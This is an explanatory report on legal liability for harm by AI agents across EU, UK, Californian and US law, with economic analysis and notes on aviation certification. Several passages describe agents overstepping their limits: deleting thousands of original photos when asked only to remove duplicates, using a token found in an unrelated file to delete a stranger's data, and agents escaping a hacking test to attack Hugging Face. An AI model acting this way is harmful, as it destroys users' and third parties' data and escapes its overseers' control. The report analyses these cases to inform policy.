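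A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product.

Proving a defect in a trained network would still be hard for an outsider, so the directive adds two kinds of help. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

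- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation too. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

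European courts had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* cites a 2015 ruling that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. That reasoning suits learned components because all copies of a network share the same faults.

### A claim over deleted photographs

The directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so the photographer whose archive a museum's agent deleted could not claim under it even if she lived in the EU. Suppose instead that a retired teacher in Lyon subscribes to an agent that tidies private cloud storage and was first marketed in January 2027. She asks it to remove duplicate photographs, but it also deletes 6,000 originals, and a recovery firm charges her €900 to restore some of them.

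1. She identifies whom to sue. The company that sells the agent under its own name is the manufacturer. The developer of the language model inside it may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If both are, she can collect the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.
2. She makes her claim plausible with her written request and a list of the missing files.
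3. The court orders the company to disclose the trace of the session and its test results on deletion. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
4. If the company complies, she can still argue that deleting originals in response to a request about duplicates is an obvious malfunction.
5. Lost photographs are typical of an agent that deletes the wrong files, so the court presumes causation.

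The company could raise the development-risk defence, arguing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the objective state of knowledge, so the company's own ignorance doesn't count. The defence would probably fail here, because unwanted deletions by agents were well known by 2027. Member states may also keep existing rules that exclude the defence.

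A second defence is that the defect arose only after the sale, but the company can't use it if the cause was software under its control, including an update or the lack of a safety update. A developer who retrains a model every month is therefore still responsible for each new version.

The company can also ask the court to reduce the award if the teacher was at fault, perhaps because she ignored a warning. Someone else's mistake doesn't reduce the award, and a clause in her subscription that limits the company's liability has no effect against her. She should recover the €900, but compensation for the sentimental value of the lost photographs depends on French law.

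Under the directive, the claimant only needs to show that the product was less safe than she was entitled to expect, whereas a negligence claim would have required her to explain what a careful developer would have done differently.

### Harm outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost data. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects has suffered none of these. Hugging Face could not have claimed for the July intrusion because it is a company. Even an individual harmed by such an intrusion might be unable to claim, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This may be true of a model that escapes from a test.

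The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims outside the product directive therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents, including some during testing, have renewed calls for legislation.

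### California's AB 316

California took a narrower approach with AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) explains that defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI itself caused it. The statute bars the defence that the AI did so "autonomously".

AB 316 leaves other defences in place. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or company was partly at fault. The statute creates no new type of claim, and the claimant has to prove the same elements as before.

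The permitted argument that harm was unforeseeable can come close to the forbidden argument that the agent acted on its own. Suppose an agent deletes a stranger's data with a token it found in an unrelated file. The deployer may still argue that no reasonable deployer would have expected an agent to search that file for a token. This argument describes the same event as the forbidden one, but it concerns what people could have known, which has always been a question in negligence law.

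The practical effect may be small, because courts were already unwilling to accept the barred defence, as in the Air Canada case. The clearest benefit is that claimants in California no longer have to spend time and money arguing against it.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself only if the government has authorised it and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, has accepted responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be guilty of offences that arise from the way the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. The user is still responsible for matters like insurance and the condition of the car.

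The car can end the immunity by issuing a transition demand, which gives the user a set time to take over. Once that time runs out, the user is responsible for the driving again. This resembles the autopilot rule that Elish criticised, under which a failed handover became the pilot's fault alone. The Act reduces the danger by requiring the demand to allow enough time and the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties.

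If an authorised company's cars drive badly, the regulator can fine it, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if it leads to a death or serious injury. The immunity would not have covered the Tempe safety driver, because Uber's car was a prototype that she was supposed to supervise.

An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. It requires the car's insurer to pay the victim of an accident that the car caused while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence or a product defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so any dispute over the software is between two companies that can afford experts.

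The Act requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is more demanding than a comparison with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a record like Waymo's would not automatically be enough. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, but it moved up the start of permits for small driverless taxi and bus pilots to spring 2026.

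### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on developers (called "providers" in the Act) and deployers, and regulators can fine those who break them. It does not provide for compensation. The duties on logging and oversight apply to high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. An agent that handles a shop's refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

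A high-risk system must automatically record events while it operates. The log must make it possible to identify risky situations and to monitor the system after it goes on sale. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under the product liability directive, a victim has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. If she discovers the harm after eight months, the company may already have legally deleted the log. A court can order the company to disclose only the evidence it has, so she would have to rely on the presumption for cases that are too difficult to prove.

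The developer must design the system so that a person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, supervisors should be made aware of the danger of automation bias, but awareness doesn't ensure that they catch errors, and deployers don't have to measure how many the supervisors miss. One of the Act's stricter rules requires two people to separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

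These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### Bills before the US Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Existing law often doesn't do that, since American courts usually require proof of carelessness and the main hacking statute requires proof of intent. Law professor Gabriel Weil warned that current law might hold nobody liable if an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. In October a White House group told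 AI firms to report incidents and repair any harm, but its instruction gives victims no claim of their own.

Two senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want to amend that hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, through an AI Agent Accountability Act. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. In OpenAI's July incident, the first condition would be easy to prove because the company was running a hacking benchmark at the time, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

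Accounts of the test for operators (deployers) differ. In the Taiwanese report, operators are liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), which previewed the bill, describes liability for reckless deployment. An operator who ignored warnings might be guilty under the second but not the first. The test for developers is unusual for a criminal statute because "should have known" is the language of negligence. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

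Representative Lori Trahan's draft goes further on compensation. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Under such a rule, the photographer could win a suit against the model's developer even though the museum chose the agent's permissions. The museum would then have less reason to restrict its agent, unless the developer could recover the money from it.

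The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, relies mainly on regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

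An older proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, would change the burden of proof. It has separate sections on developers and deployers, restricts contract terms that unfairly limit liability, and creates a right to sue in federal court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect from the circumstances without proof of a specific one. This would help claimants in a similar way to the EU's presumptions.

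| Proposal | Who would be liable | Basis of liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Unreasonable safeguards or reckless use | Announced October 1, not law |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm to third parties, even with reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 7 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
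| AI LEAD Act | Developers and deployers | Mainly product liability, including strict liability | Bill from 2025, not law |

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another draft bill, from March 2026, that combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. This draft would replace state AI regulation, unlike the three bills for regulating advanced models.

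### What strict liability changes

Strict liability and negligence can lead a deployer to take the same precautions, as in the earlier example of a $200,000 archive, where the deployer had an expected loss of $2 per job and no cheap way to prevent it. But the deployer will run a different number of jobs under each rule, a point the economist Steven Shavell developed in 1980.

Suppose the deployer makes a profit of $1 on each folder its agent tidies and $50 on each database it moves, before paying for any harm. Under negligence it pays nothing for harm, because it took reasonable care, so it offers both services. Tidying a million folders a year then earns it $1 million and destroys ten archives worth $2 million in total. Under strict liability the deployer would lose $1 on the average folder, so it would stop tidying folders or raise its price, and would continue to move databases. A judge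 in a negligence case can't easily produce this result, because the judge decides whether the deployer did the job carefully, not whether it should do so many.

The same calculation can go wrong if other people benefit. If each tidied folder also saved somebody else $1.50, the service would do more good than harm, yet strict liability might still end it. Strict liability can also give victims less reason to keep backups, unless careless victims receive lower compensation, as the EU directive allows.

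Neither rule works well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company with $10 million in assets loses no more from a $1 billion accident than from a $10 million one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Legislators can respond by requiring insurance or by placing the liability on richer companies. LawAI argues for the second approach for deliberate misuse, because attackers often have little money. It would hold developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

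The Future of Life Institute's model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would similarly treat the most advanced AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, a legal category that has long included blasting with explosives. It would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm. A companion bill on ordinary product liability would void business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto others (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

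Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard suggest choosing the rule by type of system. They adapt medieval English animal law, classifying systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone is accountable | No one is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
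| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Comparing software agents to animals is useful because it separates the question of accountability from that of danger. Owners of Pomeranians compensate people for mistakes, owners of pit bulls face closer regulation, society mostly tolerates foxes, and medieval communities exterminated wolves. The comparison doesn't settle how careful an owner must be, but English law on real animals does. A tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was, while a dog's keeper is generally strictly liable only if the dog has a dangerous trait that the keeper knew about. If the rule for dogs applied to agents, developers would face stricter liability once their own tests had revealed a dangerous tendency.

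The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's account, in OpenAI's own test, so everyone knew whose they were. That makes them closer to escaped pit bulls than to wolves, although Farrar's article presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Liability rules apply after harm occurs, but in aviation a manufacturer has to convince a regulator beforehand. For ordinary software, it does this mostly by following a standard called DO-178C. Engineers write down requirements, trace every piece of code back to one of them, and test the code. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

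This procedure reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The program that runs an ACAS Xu network consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero. A handful of test inputs would execute every line, even if the weights were random. The network's behaviour comes from its thousands of weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed an additional process called learning assurance, which treats the data and the training as things to be engineered and checked. Its 2024 guidance covers components that assist or work with people and that no longer learn once in service. The developer has to:

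- define the conditions in which the component will operate,
- show that the data cover those conditions and are accurate,
- keep the test data separate from the training data,
- justify the expectation that performance will carry over to new inputs,
- check the component again after converting it for the aircraft's computer.

The last step matters because conversion often reduces the precision of the numbers, which can invalidate earlier proofs. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a first set of detailed specifications for AI. In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration likewise separates components that have finished learning from those that continue to learn, which are harder to assure.

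Formal proof can serve as part of this evidence. A supplement to DO-178C already lets developers of ordinary code replace some tests with proofs if they justify the method. For learned components, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied in 2023 how proofs could support learning assurance, using a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part. A proof can establish that small changes in the sensor readings never change the prediction by more than a set amount, but the developer needs other evidence that the training data represent real flights. If a verifier's answer replaces a test, the developer also has to show that the verifier is reliable, which is a serious demand given how many tools gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition.

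Developers can reduce what they have to prove about the network by adding a conventional monitor and a fallback. The regulator can then assess the monitor by established methods, and the consequences are less serious if the network fails. ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to certification because its original score table serves as the specification. Developers of a component that recognises runways from camera images depend much more on the quality of the data.

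### Evidence on the effects of these rules

Few people have been able to measure the effects of the new rules. AB 316 is eleven months old, and the main provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act and the AI Act's logging duties have yet to take effect. The European Commission must evaluate the product liability directive by December 9, 2030. Its report must cover costs and benefits, a comparison with other OECD countries, and whether companies can get product liability insurance.

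The directive also requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts and the Commission to collect them in a public database. The database will show how judges use the presumptions, but not how many companies settled or how many victims never sued. A drop in lawsuits could mean that agents had become safer, that companies were deploying fewer of them, or that claims had become so easy to win that companies settled before trial. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need counts of incidents and of agents' actions from before and after the change in the law.
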